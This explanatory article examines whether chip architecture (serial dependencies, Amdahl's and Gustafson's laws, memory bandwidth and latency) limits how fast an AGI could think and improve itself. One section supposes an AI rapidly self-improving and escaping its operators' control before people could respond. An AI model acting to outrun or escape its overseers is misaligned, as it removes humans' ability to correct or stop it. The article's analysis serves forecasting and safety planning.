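# Does hardware architecture limit how fast an artificial general intelligence could run and improve itself?

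## What it means for an AI to run faster

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI that could do almost any intellectual work a person can. Many writers expect an AGI to think much faster than people because it would run on electronic hardware, and some expect it to use that speed to design better versions of itself. Whether it could do so depends partly on how long a chip takes to fetch data from memory and how much adding chips improves performance.

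Suppose a company has an AI that matches a human researcher in skill and speed, and then gives it a thousand times more chips. The AI might think a thousand times faster and finish a year of reasoning in about nine hours. Or the company might now have a thousand AI researchers, each no faster than the original. Both outcomes can use the same amount of arithmetic per second, yet they differ greatly in what they can achieve. A thousand researchers can try a thousand ideas at once, but they cannot easily speed up work in which each idea depends on the one before.

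### How a chip produces text

Most large AI models run on graphics processing units (GPUs). *How to Think About GPUs* describes a modern GPU as a set of cores that specialise in multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers, connected to fast memory. The H100, a GPU from the American company NVIDIA, has 132 such cores. Multiplying two large matrices takes many multiplications and additions, most of which do not depend on each other, so the cores can work at the same time. Engineers measure a chip's arithmetic speed in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). This speed depends on the precision of the numbers. NVIDIA lists its current Rubin GPU at 35 petaFLOP/s (35 million billion operations per second) for training with very short, four-bit numbers, and at 33 teraFLOP/s, about a thousandth of that rate, for the 64-bit numbers that many scientific simulations need.

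The model is a long list of numbers, called weights, stored in memory beside the processor until the cores use them. Rubin has 288 gigabytes of this memory, known as high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The processor can read or write 19.2 terabytes per second, a rate called its memory bandwidth, so reading the whole memory once takes 15 milliseconds, however fast the cores are. Many large models need more memory than one chip has, so operators spread them over several chips, which exchange data over links called the interconnect. Bandwidth drops with distance. Each Rubin GPU has 3 terabytes per second of bandwidth to the other GPUs in its 72-GPU rack and 0.45 terabytes per second to the network outside.

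A link also has latency, the delay before one operation, message or answer is complete. *Inference Economics of Language Models*, by the research group Epoch AI, gives the example of an all-reduce, in which several chips combine their partial results and all receive the sum. On a server with H100 chips, one common method takes at least 30 microseconds, even when the chips combine only a single byte. In that time, a Rubin GPU at its four-bit rate could do about a trillion operations.

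A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. *Introduction*, the opening chapter of an online book on running such models, uses the five-token prompt "The quick brown fox jumps" as an example. The model processes all five tokens in a single forward pass, which is one run through every layer of the network, and outputs scores for the possible next tokens. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. *Framing LLM Inference* explains that for each new token, the hardware must read all the active weights (many models use only some of their weights for any one token) and a stored record of the text so far. In ordinary generation, the model cannot start on the seventh token until the sixth exists. Today's models also do much of their reasoning by writing intermediate text before they answer, so the speed of this loop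 is the closest measure of how fast they think.

### Speed, throughput, copies and quality

"Faster" can mean higher serial speed or higher throughput. Serial speed is how quickly one line of thought advances when each step needs the result of the previous one. For a language model, it is the number of tokens per second for one user. Throughput is the total work a system finishes per second across all its tasks. *All About Transformer Inference* notes that only throughput matters during training, but latency, the delay a user experiences, also matters once people use the model. It adds that keeping the hardware fully busy does not always give each user better service.

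An example in *Inference Arithmetic* shows how much the speed of each copy of an AI can differ from the total output of all the copies. A model with 69 billion parameters (also called weights) serves 64 users at once on hardware with a memory bandwidth of 6.7 terabytes per second. Each step produces one token for every user and takes 12.75 milliseconds, the time needed to read 69.3 gigabytes of shared weights and a combined 16.1 gigabytes of the users' separate stored text. With only one user, a step still takes 10.4 milliseconds, because the hardware must still read all the weights. If each user stands for one copy of an AI researcher, a copy running alone produces about 96 tokens per second, while 64 copies running together produce about 78 each, or about 5,000 in total.

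| Set-up | Tokens per second for each copy | Tokens per second in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 copy on one machine | 96 | 96 |
| 64 copies on one machine | 78 | about 5,000 |
| 64,000 copies on 1,000 machines | 78 | about 5 million |

Shutting down 63 of the 64 copies speeds up the remaining copy by less than a quarter. Buying 999 more machines and running them the same way multiplies throughput by a thousand but does not change serial speed. An operator can make one copy faster by splitting it across many chips, so that each chip reads a smaller share of the weights. The speedup has a limit that depends heavily on the links between the chips.

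Speed is also distinct from quality of thought. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of a chapter by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and a quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all. In the summary's example, a person running at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel would find it only a bit sooner than one. More hardware can also improve quality by allowing a larger model, but a larger model usually has more weights to read for every token, so it tends to think more slowly on the same machine.

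Running many copies of an AI may not be equivalent to running one copy faster. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky discusses a 1999 chess game between Garry Kasparov and a "World Team" of more than fifty thousand people, about five thousand of whom voted on a typical move. The team played far better than its strongest individual members but still lost, after 62 moves and four months. Yudkowsky takes this as a sign that people combine their thinking poorly, though he adds that Kasparov was apparently reading the team's forum during the game, which weakens the evidence considerably. He also notes that AI copies could pass skills directly to one another, which people cannot do. A thousand copies of an AI might therefore accomplish more than a thousand people, but still less than one mind running a thousand times faster.

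### The argument from speed to runaway improvement

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to surpass people at all intellectual work would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could build a better machine, which could build a better one still. He called this an "intelligence explosion". The process is now commonly called recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves AI systems and the improved systems make the next improvement. An argument with four premises connects this process to speed.

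1. Electronic components switch far faster than neurons.
2. A mind on electronic hardware could therefore think far faster than a human, and more hardware would make it faster still.
3. A faster mind would improve AI, itself included, in less time.
4. The cycle could repeat until it outran any human response.

Hardly anyone states this argument in exactly this form, and those who come closest are more confident in some parts than others. The best-known version of its first part is Bostrom's. In his talk *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* he compared a neuron, which fires perhaps 200 times a second, with a transistor, which operates at gigahertz rates (billions of cycles per second). He said that nerve signals travel at 100 metres per second at most, while signals in a computer can travel at the speed of light. He also pointed out that a brain has to fit inside a skull,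 while a computer can fill a warehouse.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes what a faster mind could do, in a passage reproduced in Milan's *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024). Its simplest example is a whole brain emulation, a working copy of a human brain in software. At ten thousand times the speed of a biological brain, the emulation could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. The arithmetic is right, but the passage assumes these speedups rather than deriving them from any particular machine.

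*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, comes closer to a derivation. It compares a transistor that can switch a billion times a second with a neuron that fires a hundred times a second, a ratio of ten million. If the work of each neural spike takes a thousand transistor operations in sequence, the machine is still ten thousand times faster. The supplement presents this as a lower bound on one aspect of what physics permits, not as a prediction of how many operations a faithful simulation of a neuron would take. Critics reply that clock rate is not the same as thinking speed, since a single step of thought may need a lot of data from memory.

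Yudkowsky's 2013 report makes the fullest case for why speed would matter to an AI that does research. He treats time as an economic resource that lets events happen one after another, and calls it "serial causal depth". For example, nobody could have invented the transistor before someone discovered electricity. He notes that Intel did not try to produce new generations of chips twice as fast by doubling its research staff, and infers that the company expected its best future discoveries to depend on others it had yet to make. Neurons fire only about a hundred times a second, so anything a person does in one second can involve at most about a hundred steps in a row, even if billions of neurons take part. Yudkowsky estimates that a processor from 2013 could go through about 10¹⁴ successive events in a day.

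He then weighs two objections. The first is that the earliest capable AI might run slowly even while using a large share of the world's computing power, which would make it hard to speed up without better chips. He finds this plausible, but replies that an AI with so much hardware and such poor algorithms would have more to gain from improving the algorithms. The second is that fast thought may be of little use without fast instruments and fast physical work. He concedes that if every astronomer worked twice as fast, limited telescope time would mostly hold them up. But most laboratories close at night so that their researchers can sleep, and he infers from this that thinking, rather than equipment, limits the pace of work in most fields.

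Yudkowsky's conclusion is more cautious than the four premises. He thinks further gains in hardware speed are unlikely to be a key continuing factor in an intelligence explosion, noting that serial speeds had barely risen since 2004 even though Intel kept building new factories. He expects the gains to come mainly from better algorithms and from an AI spreading onto existing hardware. A limit on chip speed would therefore weaken the simple version of the argument more than his own.

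Part of Yudkowsky's report concerns delay, which matters as much as the size of each improvement. He describes the first nuclear reactor, in which each fission led on average to 1.0006 further fissions. The reaction took two minutes to double because a small fraction of the neutrons came out late. Without that delay, the same multiplication factor would have doubled it every tenth of a second, some 1,200 times faster. He uses the reactor to frame the question, not as a model of AI. An AI that rewrites its own software might finish a round of improvement quickly, while one that has to wait for new instruments or chips would have a slow step in every round.

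Bostrom expresses the pace of improvement as optimisation power, the skilled effort that goes into making a system smarter, divided by recalcitrance, the difficulty of making it smarter still. A hardware bottleneck would count as recalcitrance. *Superintelligence 6*, from the same reading group, reconstructs his reasoning as follows. Once AI reaches human level, the effort that goes into it rises and the difficulty probably does not, so within minutes to years the system itself supplies most of the effort. From then on, the effort grows along with the system's ability. *Superintelligence 6* also expresses doubt that this argument holds. Yudkowsky suggests two human reaction times for comparison: weeks or months for powerful governments and bureaucracies, and minutes or seconds for individuals, who have less power.

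### What depends on the answer

Hardware limits affect how much warning people would have before an AI could cause a catastrophe, for instance by escaping its operators' control. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years, and that the results could include new weapons of mass destruction. Sandberg (2018), in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, uses the term "cybernetic gaps" for the growing difference in speed between computation and the people or systems meant to control it. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that it takes about three months to train a new leading model, many months to bring new chip technology into factories and produce a stock of chips, and years to build new factories. If each round of improvement needed new chips, governments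 could watch the construction sites and shipments and would have time to act. But if better software on existing chips were enough, outsiders might see only a data centre that was already running.

Opinions vary widely on how much hardware would limit an AI. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that digital minds could be overwhelmingly faster than biological ones on hardware that existed in 2025. In the forecast behind the scenario *AI 2027*, as *My Takeaways From AI 2027* describes it, many small gains, including higher serial speed for AI researchers, compound into superintelligence in about a year even with a fixed supply of computing power. Davidson and colleagues give roughly even odds that software improvement alone could sustain accelerating progress, and higher odds if AI also improves chip technology and builds the chips. Yudkowsky tentatively attributes to the economist Robin Hanson the view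 that no single AI would contribute more than a small part of total progress, and that growth would speed up gradually across the whole economy. Jacob Cannell, quoted by a commenter on *contra yudkowsky on ai doom*, argues that a superintelligence on non-exotic hardware could not think much faster than an artificial brain on equivalent hardware. The most pessimistic position about self-improvement, which Yudkowsky describes without endorsing, is that each further step in ability requires exponentially more computing, so self-improvement soon peters out.

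## Why more processors stop helping: steps that must wait for one another

A company that wants a single copy of an AI to think faster can divide the AI's computation among more processors, but this helps only if the processors can work at the same time. A step that needs the result of another step has to wait for it. Since the 1960s, computer scientists have studied how much this waiting slows a computation.

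### Work and span

How well a computation divides among processors depends on its work, the total number of operations, and its span, the longest chain of operations that must happen in order. Adding up 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 additions. A single processor that keeps a running total does them one after another, so the span is 1,023. But 512 processors can add the numbers in pairs, then add the 512 sums in pairs, and so on, reaching the total in ten rounds. This takes the same 1,023 additions, but the span is only 10, and a 513th processor would not speed it up.

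The running time can never be less than the span, nor less than the work divided by the number of processors. Richard Brent, in *The Parallel Evaluation of General Arithmetic Expressions* (1974), proved that a computation can come close to these two limits:

time on *p* processors ≤ span + (work − span) / *p*

To prove the formula, suppose that with unlimited processors the computation takes *t* rounds, and that round *i* contains *s* operations. With only *p* processors, the round takes *s*/*p* steps, rounded up, which is at most (*s* + *p* − 1)/*p*. Summing over all *t* rounds gives the formula. For the 1,024 numbers and 32 processors, the bound is about 42 steps (the true figure is 36). People often use a simpler and slightly looser version, work/*p* + span. When there are few processors, the first term dominates, and doubling the number of processors nearly halves the time. Once the number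 of processors exceeds work divided by span, about 100 here, the second term dominates and adding more helps little. Brent left out the time needed to fetch data and communicate between processors, so real machines do worse than his formula.

The main theorem of the same paper shows that a different method can sometimes shorten a long chain. The usual way to evaluate a deeply nested expression such as *a* + *x*(*b* + *y*(*c* + …)) is to start at the innermost bracket and work outwards, so the chain is about as long as the expression. Brent showed how to break any such expression into parts that processors can evaluate at the same time. An expression with a million values then takes about 80 steps instead of a million, but requires up to ten times as many operations and about three million processors.

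### Amdahl's law and Gustafson's reply

Gene Amdahl (1967) made the best-known argument about the limits of parallel machines. In his data, housekeeping tasks such as data management accounted for 40% of the instructions that computers executed, and these tasks appeared to be sequential. He thought a dedicated machine might halve that share but was very unlikely to cut it by a factor of three. He concluded that housekeeping would limit throughput to five to seven times the sequential rate, even if a separate processor handled it.

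Amdahl's paper contains no equations, but the law that now bears his name is easy to derive. Suppose a job takes one unit of time on one processor, and a fraction *s* of that time goes to steps that must happen in order. With *N* processors, the rest of the job shrinks from 1 − *s* to (1 − *s*)/*N*, while the serial part stays the same:

speedup = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*)

If 1% of the job is serial, 1,000 processors finish it in 0.01 + 0.00099 of the original time, about 91 times faster. Adding more processors can't reduce the time below 0.01 of the original, so the speedup never exceeds 100.

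In *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, Gustafson (1988) reported results that seemed to break this limit. He and his colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories ran three programs with serial fractions of 0.4% to 0.8% on 1,024 processors. Amdahl's formula gives such programs a speedup of roughly 110 to 200, but the team measured speedups of 1,016 to 1,021.

Amdahl held the size of the problem fixed, while Gustafson held the running time fixed. Gustafson argued that scientists who get a bigger machine rarely rerun their old problem on it. They choose a finer grid or add detail, and the run takes as long as before. The parallel part of the job then grows with the machine, while serial parts such as loading the program stay about the same size. If the enlarged job takes one unit of time on *N* processors, and *s*′ is the serial share of that time, a single processor would need *s*′ + (1 − *s*′)*N* units.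 Gustafson called the ratio of the two times the scaled speedup. The table assumes a serial share of 1% in both formulas.

| Processors | Same job, finished sooner (Amdahl) | Bigger job in the same time (Gustafson) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 times faster | 9.9 times as much work |
| 100 | 50 times faster | 99 times as much work |
| 1,000 | 91 times faster | 990 times as much work |
| 10,000 | 99 times faster | 9,900 times as much work |

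Both columns are correct, but Gustafson's describes throughput. A particular line of reasoning is a job of fixed size, and doing 990 times as much work in the same hour does not by itself make that job finish sooner. Using more processors to finish a fixed problem sooner is called strong scaling, and Amdahl's formula gives the maximum speedup.

### Problems that may have no parallel shortcut

Amdahl's serial fraction describes a particular program, and someone might write a better program for the same problem. Complexity theorists, who study how the resources a problem needs grow with its size, ask whether any program for the problem could have a short span.

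Theorists define P as the class of problems that one processor can solve in a number of steps no greater than some fixed power of the input's size. NC is the class of problems within P that a machine with enough processors can solve in a number of steps that grows only as a fixed power of the logarithm of that size. For a million items, the logarithm (to base 2) is about 20, and its square is about 400. Adding numbers and evaluating Brent's expressions are both in NC. The definition lets the number of processors grow as any fixed power of the input's size, so a method can qualify even if it needs a trillion processors for a million items, which is more than anyone could build.

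The P-complete problems are the ones in P that seem hardest to parallelise. The standard example is the circuit value problem, which is to find the output bit of a network of logic gates, given its input bits. The obvious method works through the gates in order. Unlike in Brent's expressions, many later gates can use the same intermediate result, so writing the network as a single expression can make it exponentially longer. Every problem in P can be converted into a circuit value problem, so a fast parallel method for solving circuit value problems would work for all of P. Most theorists believe no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

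Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, apply this theory to AI. They call a problem inherently serial if it lies outside the class TC, which contains the same problems as NC. They hypothesize that progress on many important tasks, including reasoning, decision making and predicting physical systems, requires more steps in sequence, not just more parallel computation. They illustrate this with Sudoku. A solver can fill in many squares of an easy puzzle independently, but in a hard one each square depends on others, so extra solvers help little even if the total amount of work is the same.

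The theoretical case is strongest for simulated worlds with simple rules. Rule 110 is a row of on-or-off cells, each of which updates based on its own state and those of its two neighbours. The rule fits in an eight-line table, yet with a suitable starting row it can carry out any computation. If someone could always predict a distant row without working through the rows in between, they could shortcut every other computation in P. Idealised billiard balls can also act as a computer, so the same holds for exact predictions of colliding objects.

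The evidence is more mixed for mathematical reasoning. Liu and colleagues point out that a school maths problem is a small network of arithmetic steps, and that the general problem of evaluating such networks is P-complete. But any particular school problem may need only five steps, so the general result implies little about it. They also cite measurements on four sets of competition problems, in which a model that reasoned in one long chain beat a model that used the same number of tokens on several shorter attempts and took a majority vote. In a simulated humanoid control task, an eight-layer network outperformed a four-layer network that was sixteen times wider. These results suggest that depth is often the better use of computing power, but they don't show that no parallel method could match it, since majority voting is a crude way to combine attempts.

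### What a language model can compute before it writes

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of network that processes every token of its input at the same time. Each layer performs a huge number of independent operations, but the next layer cannot start until it has their results. A longer prompt adds work to every layer but doesn't add layers, so for a given model, the chain of dependent steps in one forward pass is almost as long for a ten-word question as for a thousand-page file.

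*On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a 2026 overview, reports that essentially all known results place transformers that write no intermediate steps inside TC⁰, the class of problems that a circuit can solve with a fixed number of levels, whatever the size of the input. TC⁰ is a small part of NC, so under the usual assumptions, no such transformer can solve the circuit value problem for inputs of every length in a single pass. Widening the model would not be a practical fix, because at a fixed depth the width would have to grow faster than any power of the input's length, as *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows.

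Writing out intermediate steps, or chain of thought, removes this limit because each new token becomes an input to the next forward pass. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a transformer of fixed depth that writes *T* steps can solve any problem that a circuit with *T* gates can. According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), a chain that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length adds little power, while one that grows in proportion to the input's length makes the model more powerful on sequential problems. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) describes a 2021 experiment consistent with this, in which a six-billion-parameter model's accuracy on school maths problems fell from 20.6% to 5.2% when researchers trained it to answer without intermediate steps.

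A model can also take more steps without writing anything, by running its text through the same layers repeatedly. *Looped Transformers* (2026) describes a result by Merrill and Sabharwal about transformers given blank "padding" tokens, which let them do more calculations in parallel. With a fixed number of layers, these transformers stayed within TC⁰ even with a large amount of padding. When the number of loops could also grow as a power of the logarithm of the input's length, they could solve exactly the problems in NC.

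Another candidate is the diffusion model, which starts with random noise and cleans it up over many rounds. Such models mostly produce images, but some researchers use them for text. Liu and colleagues prove that if the network inside a diffusion model is limited to TC⁰, the whole system stays in that class even with more rounds. The proof assumes that the network is well trained and that the number of independent features in the answer does not grow, so the limit might not apply to other designs.

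A problem with a long unavoidable chain of steps therefore needs many passes in a row, whether the model writes words in between or loops silently. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) notes that the depth of a circuit corresponds to the time it would take on a machine with one processor for every gate. Even unlimited hardware cannot remove that time. In the earlier example of 64 copies on one machine, each copy wrote 78 tokens per second, so a chain of 100,000 tokens would take about 21 minutes. Adding more machines of the same kind would not shorten this. The problem may not require all 100,000 tokens, but for most reasoning tasks nobody knows how many are necessary.

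### A test from molecular dynamics

Scientists have run into the same limit for decades in molecular dynamics, the simulation of moving atoms. The computer calculates the forces on every atom, moves the atoms a tiny distance and starts again from their new positions. Each step usually covers a few femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second), and no step can start before the previous one ends. Some processes in living cells take milliseconds, and simulating one millisecond at one femtosecond per step takes a trillion steps.

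Many researchers who use molecular dynamics need longer simulations more than bigger ones. *Redesigning GROMACS Halo Exchange* (2025), about a widely used simulation program, notes that studies of biological molecules commonly involve tens to hundreds of thousands of atoms, and that the main way to improve performance is still to cut the time each step takes. This makes the method a good test of strong scaling.

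Santos and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the Molecular Dynamics Timescale Barrier Using a Wafer-Scale System*, ran a molecular dynamics simulation on a chip made by Cerebras that is about as large as a dinner plate and has 850,000 cores. They assigned one core to each atom. The chip completed 179 times as many steps per second as Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that can do more than a billion billion calculations per second. Later in 2024, LLNL's *NNSA researchers break the molecular-dynamics timescale barrier with world's largest chip* reported a speed 457 times Frontier's, with 699,000 steps per second for 800,000 atoms of the metal tantalum. Cerebras (2024) then announced a speed 748 times Frontier's.

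These figures are consistent. The second and third both imply that Frontier ran at about 1,530 steps per second, and at that rate the original 179-fold lead corresponds to about 274,000 steps per second on the wafer. The lead therefore grew because the wafer got faster, on the same generation of chip. The 457-fold lead is a fairer comparison than the 748-fold one, which uses a wafer run with 200,000 atoms, while the Frontier rate appears to come from the run with 800,000.

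*Breaking the mold* (Perez, Thompson and colleagues, 2024) describes the 200,000-atom run and collects speed records going back to 1964. The list includes Anton 3, the latest in a family of machines built only to simulate biological molecules. The last column of the table below gives throughput, which is the number of atoms multiplied by steps per second.

| Machine | Atoms | Steps per second | Atom-steps per second |
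|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 800,000 | about 1,530 | 1.2 billion |
| Cerebras wafer, one core per atom | 800,000 | about 700,000 | 560 billion |
| Cerebras wafer, four cores per atom | 200,000 | 1,144,000 | 229 billion |
| Anton 3 | 24,000 | 980,000 | 24 billion |

A simulation of a trillion steps would take 21 years at Frontier's rate and ten days at the wafer's top rate. Yet Frontier is by far the more powerful machine. According to Perez and colleagues, it processes about 25 trillion atom-steps per second when it simulates trillions of atoms, some 45 times the wafer's best throughput.

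Frontier is slower on the smaller problem because its processors spend little of their time calculating. The machine has about 75,000 graphics processors (GPUs), so an even split of 800,000 atoms would give each one about eleven. Perez and colleagues estimate that a GPU needs millions of atoms to stay busy with simple force models like this one. Neighbouring processors must also exchange their atoms' positions after every step, and network delays and the delay in starting each new GPU task take far longer than the arithmetic. For small systems, Frontier reached its highest speed on a single GPU, which avoided messages between processors. Even then, it simulated less than 0.3 microseconds per day, or about 3,500 steps per second.

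Each core on the wafer can read its own small memory in one clock cycle and reach the next core in one more cycle. A full step of the 200,000-atom simulation takes 743 cycles, or slightly less than a microsecond. The wafer could finish 34 steps in the 30 microseconds that a server with H100 chips takes for one all-reduce.

The wafer also has a strong-scaling limit. When Perez and colleagues increased the cores per atom from one to four, the speed rose by only 63%, and five or six cores per atom were slower than four. The comparison between machines is also imperfect. The wafer used 32-bit numbers and Frontier used 64-bit numbers, which take up twice as much memory, but this difference cannot explain a gap of several hundred times. Anton 3 used a different force model, so its small deficit against the wafer is hard to interpret.

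The historical records follow the pattern one would expect from Amdahl and Gustafson. In 1964 a computer took 40 seconds for each step of a simulation with 250 atoms. From 1970 to about 2005, speeds grew roughly tenfold every decade along with processor clock rates. Clock rates then levelled off, and since 2010 the fastest simulations on ordinary machines have stayed between 10,000 and 100,000 steps per second. Simulations have kept getting larger, however. ORNL's *Breaking benchmarks* describes a run in which Frontier simulated 466 billion atoms of water and had some memory left.

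Newer simulations use neural networks to calculate the forces, which takes much more arithmetic per atom. In *Train for Accuracy, Execute at Scale* (2026), 64 GPUs ran a million-atom system about 29 times faster than one GPU, and an 11-million-atom system about 47 times faster. *Isothermal-Isobaric Molecular Dynamics with a Foundation Interatomic Potential in LAMMPS* (2026) reports a setup in which extra processors gave no speedup. Twelve processors could hold 22,000 atoms, but a single processor was fastest for a crystal of 2,000. A language model also does far more arithmetic in each step than the tantalum simulation, so delays between chips should take up a smaller share of its time.

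### Ways around the chain

Gwern argues in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that we can infer little from theorems of this kind about what an AI could achieve. He is mainly answering the writer Ramez Naam, who held that most interesting problems get so much harder as they grow that a smarter AI would gain little from its intelligence. Naam was writing about the total amount of work, but several of Gwern's replies apply to span too. The theorems usually cover exact answers to the worst cases of a general problem, while people mostly need good answers to ordinary cases. Finding the shortest tour through a set of cities is extremely hard in theory, yet programs have solved it exactly for 85,900 cities and have found a tour of 1.9 million cities within 0.05% of the shortest possible length. A solver can also replace the problem with an easier one that serves the same purpose.

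Liu and colleagues concede that a parallel method may handle most cases that come up in practice, or give approximate answers that are good enough. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of Gwern's essay *Complexity No Bar to AI* takes a middle position, arguing that complexity is still a decent guide to difficulty, especially when theorists measure the average difficulty of finding approximate answers.

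When scientists cannot run one long molecular dynamics simulation, they can combine many short ones or artificially push the atoms out of states where they get stuck. *Transferable Generative Models Bridge Femtosecond to Nanosecond Time-Step Molecular Dynamics* (2025) uses AI models to take steps of nanoseconds, about a million times longer than usual. But Perez and colleagues point out that the common sampling methods distort the natural motion of the atoms, and that methods that preserve it often require deep knowledge of the system under study. An AI that was good at inventing such shortcuts would have an advantage, at least where it could check the results.

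A machine can also use extra processors to save time by guessing a step's result, starting the next step early and checking the guess afterwards. Liu and colleagues note that the number of guesses needed grows exponentially with the length of the chain. If each step has two equally likely outcomes, guessing 20 steps correctly takes about a million attempts on average. But if each guess has a 99% chance of being right, the machine gets through 20 steps without an error in about four cases out of five. Extra processors therefore fail to speed up a chain of reasoning mainly where the next result is hard to predict.

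A different objection is that developers can replace a serial algorithm with a parallel one, as they have done before. Until the late 2010s, most language models were recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time and carry forward a summary of what they have read. Training one on a passage of 10,000 tokens took 10,000 sequential steps. Transformers soon replaced them because they can process the whole passage at once during training, which suits GPUs much better. Future designs may therefore avoid some of the limits on today's.

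This precedent applies more to training than to thinking, because transformers still generate text one token at a time. Their speed also comes with a loss of ability. According to Liu and colleagues, recurrent networks can solve inherently serial problems, while a transformer can do so only if it writes out steps or repeats its layers. Merrill and Sabharwal have suggested that any model that parallelises well must fail on such problems. If they are right, a new design could shorten chains of steps that are longer than necessary, but could not remove steps that the problem requires.

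Gwern also points out that complexity classes are based on the number of steps, not how long each one takes, so better code or specialised hardware can make a program faster by several orders of magnitude without changing its class. The Cerebras wafer ran the tantalum simulation hundreds of times faster than Frontier without skipping any steps. It was faster mostly because data took little time to reach each core.

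## Why moving data limits speed more than arithmetic does

Each core on the Cerebras wafer gets its data quickly because it sits next to its own small memory. Most computers keep the processor and the main memory apart, so every number has to cross a link between them before the processor can use it. When the link is too slow, the arithmetic units sit idle, and faster ones would not help. Engineers call this limit the von Neumann bottleneck, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who described a computer with this layout in 1945.

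A GPU has some memory on the chip itself, called SRAM. SRAM is much faster than HBM but takes up a lot of space, so a GPU typically has only tens of megabytes of it. As *The Computer Architecture of AI (in 2024)* explains, this was enough for many neural networks of around 2016, which had thousands or millions of weights. A chip could load the whole network once and then run one input after another through it. Large language models have billions of weights, so the chip has to load them a portion at a time, then load them all again for the next token.

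### The memory wall

Arithmetic capacity has grown faster than memory bandwidth for decades, a trend known as the memory wall. Ma and Patterson (2026) report in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of NVIDIA's GPUs rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold.

The gap has widened since then, though more slowly than it first appears. SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications*, a table from a semiconductor research firm, lists the H100 of 2022 at 3.35 terabytes per second and about 2 petaFLOP/s with eight-bit numbers. Rubin, with 19.2 terabytes per second and 35 petaFLOP/s, has almost 6 times the bandwidth and almost 18 times the arithmetic speed. But Rubin's arithmetic figure is for four-bit numbers, which are half as long, so each byte it reads contains twice as many weights, and it can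 read about 11 times as many weights per second as the H100.

GPU memory bandwidth rises two- to threefold with each generation, but memory latency has not improved, according to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*. Ma and Patterson put the latency of one read from current HBM at 10 to 100 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), the same range as for ordinary computer memory.

When the data needed is known in advance, a GPU can hide this delay by requesting thousands of pieces before the first one arrives. This works for a language model's weights, which the chip reads in a predictable order. It fails when each address depends on the result of the previous read, as when a program follows links through a large web of stored facts. Benchmarks that count traversed edges per second measure this kind of work. At 100 nanoseconds per read, a single chain of dependent reads can make at most 10 million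 reads per second. If each read fetches 32 bytes, the chain uses about a ten-thousandth of an H100's memory bandwidth.

Across all the world's AI chips, however, total memory bandwidth has recently grown faster than computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that the combined bandwidth of AI chips shipped since 2022 has reached 70 million terabytes per second and is growing 4.1-fold a year, while their computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year. One reason is that designers have put more memory on each chip, going from five stacks of HBM on the H100 to eight on Rubin. But bandwidth per NVIDIA chip grew only about 1.5-fold a year between those two models, so most of the total increase came from selling more chips. More chips allow more copies of an AI to run but do much less to speed up each copy.

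HBM bandwidth is also becoming more expensive. Ma and Patterson calculate that its price per unit rose by about 35% from 2023 to 2025, because taller stacks are harder to manufacture. The equivalent price for ordinary memory fell by more than half between 2022 and 2025.

### The energy needed to fetch a number

Moving data also uses far more energy than calculating with it. Fetching 64 bits from memory outside the chip takes 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), according to figures from the Stanford engineer Mark Horowitz cited in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026). Horowitz's figure for multiplying two 32-bit floating-point numbers is 3.7 picojoules, so one fetch uses as much energy as 350 to 700 multiplications.

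Horowitz's figures are for an older generation of chips and for ordinary memory, but Ma and Patterson's data on power use allow a more recent estimate. A module of ordinary memory draws 12 watts to deliver 51 gigabytes per second, or about 1,900 picojoules per 64 bits, which is within Horowitz's range. A stack of HBM draws 40 watts to deliver 1,638 gigabytes per second, or about 200 picojoules per 64 bits. Placing the memory beside the processor has therefore cut the energy needed to fetch data to about a tenth. However, arithmetic also uses less energy than it did, and Patel and Singh say that the energy needed to move data has not fallen in proportion.

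Energy use limits speed because a chip can only get rid of so much heat. Eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) running at full speed draw 40 watts each, or 320 watts in total, not counting the power used for arithmetic. Doubling the bandwidth with the same technology would double that to 640 watts.

### Arithmetic intensity and the roofline model

Whether a slow link to memory matters depends on how much the processor does with each byte it fetches. Engineers call this ratio arithmetic intensity:

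arithmetic intensity = operations performed / bytes moved to or from memory

The roofline model uses this ratio to calculate the highest speed a chip can reach on a given task:

attainable speed = the lesser of peak FLOP/s and (bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

On a graph of speed against intensity, the limit rises in a straight line until it reaches the chip's peak arithmetic speed, then stays flat, like the outline of a roof. An H100 can do 989 teraFLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, and dividing this by its memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second puts the corner at about 295 operations per byte. Tasks below that intensity are memory-bound, so faster arithmetic units would not speed them up, while tasks above it are compute-bound and would not benefit from faster memory.

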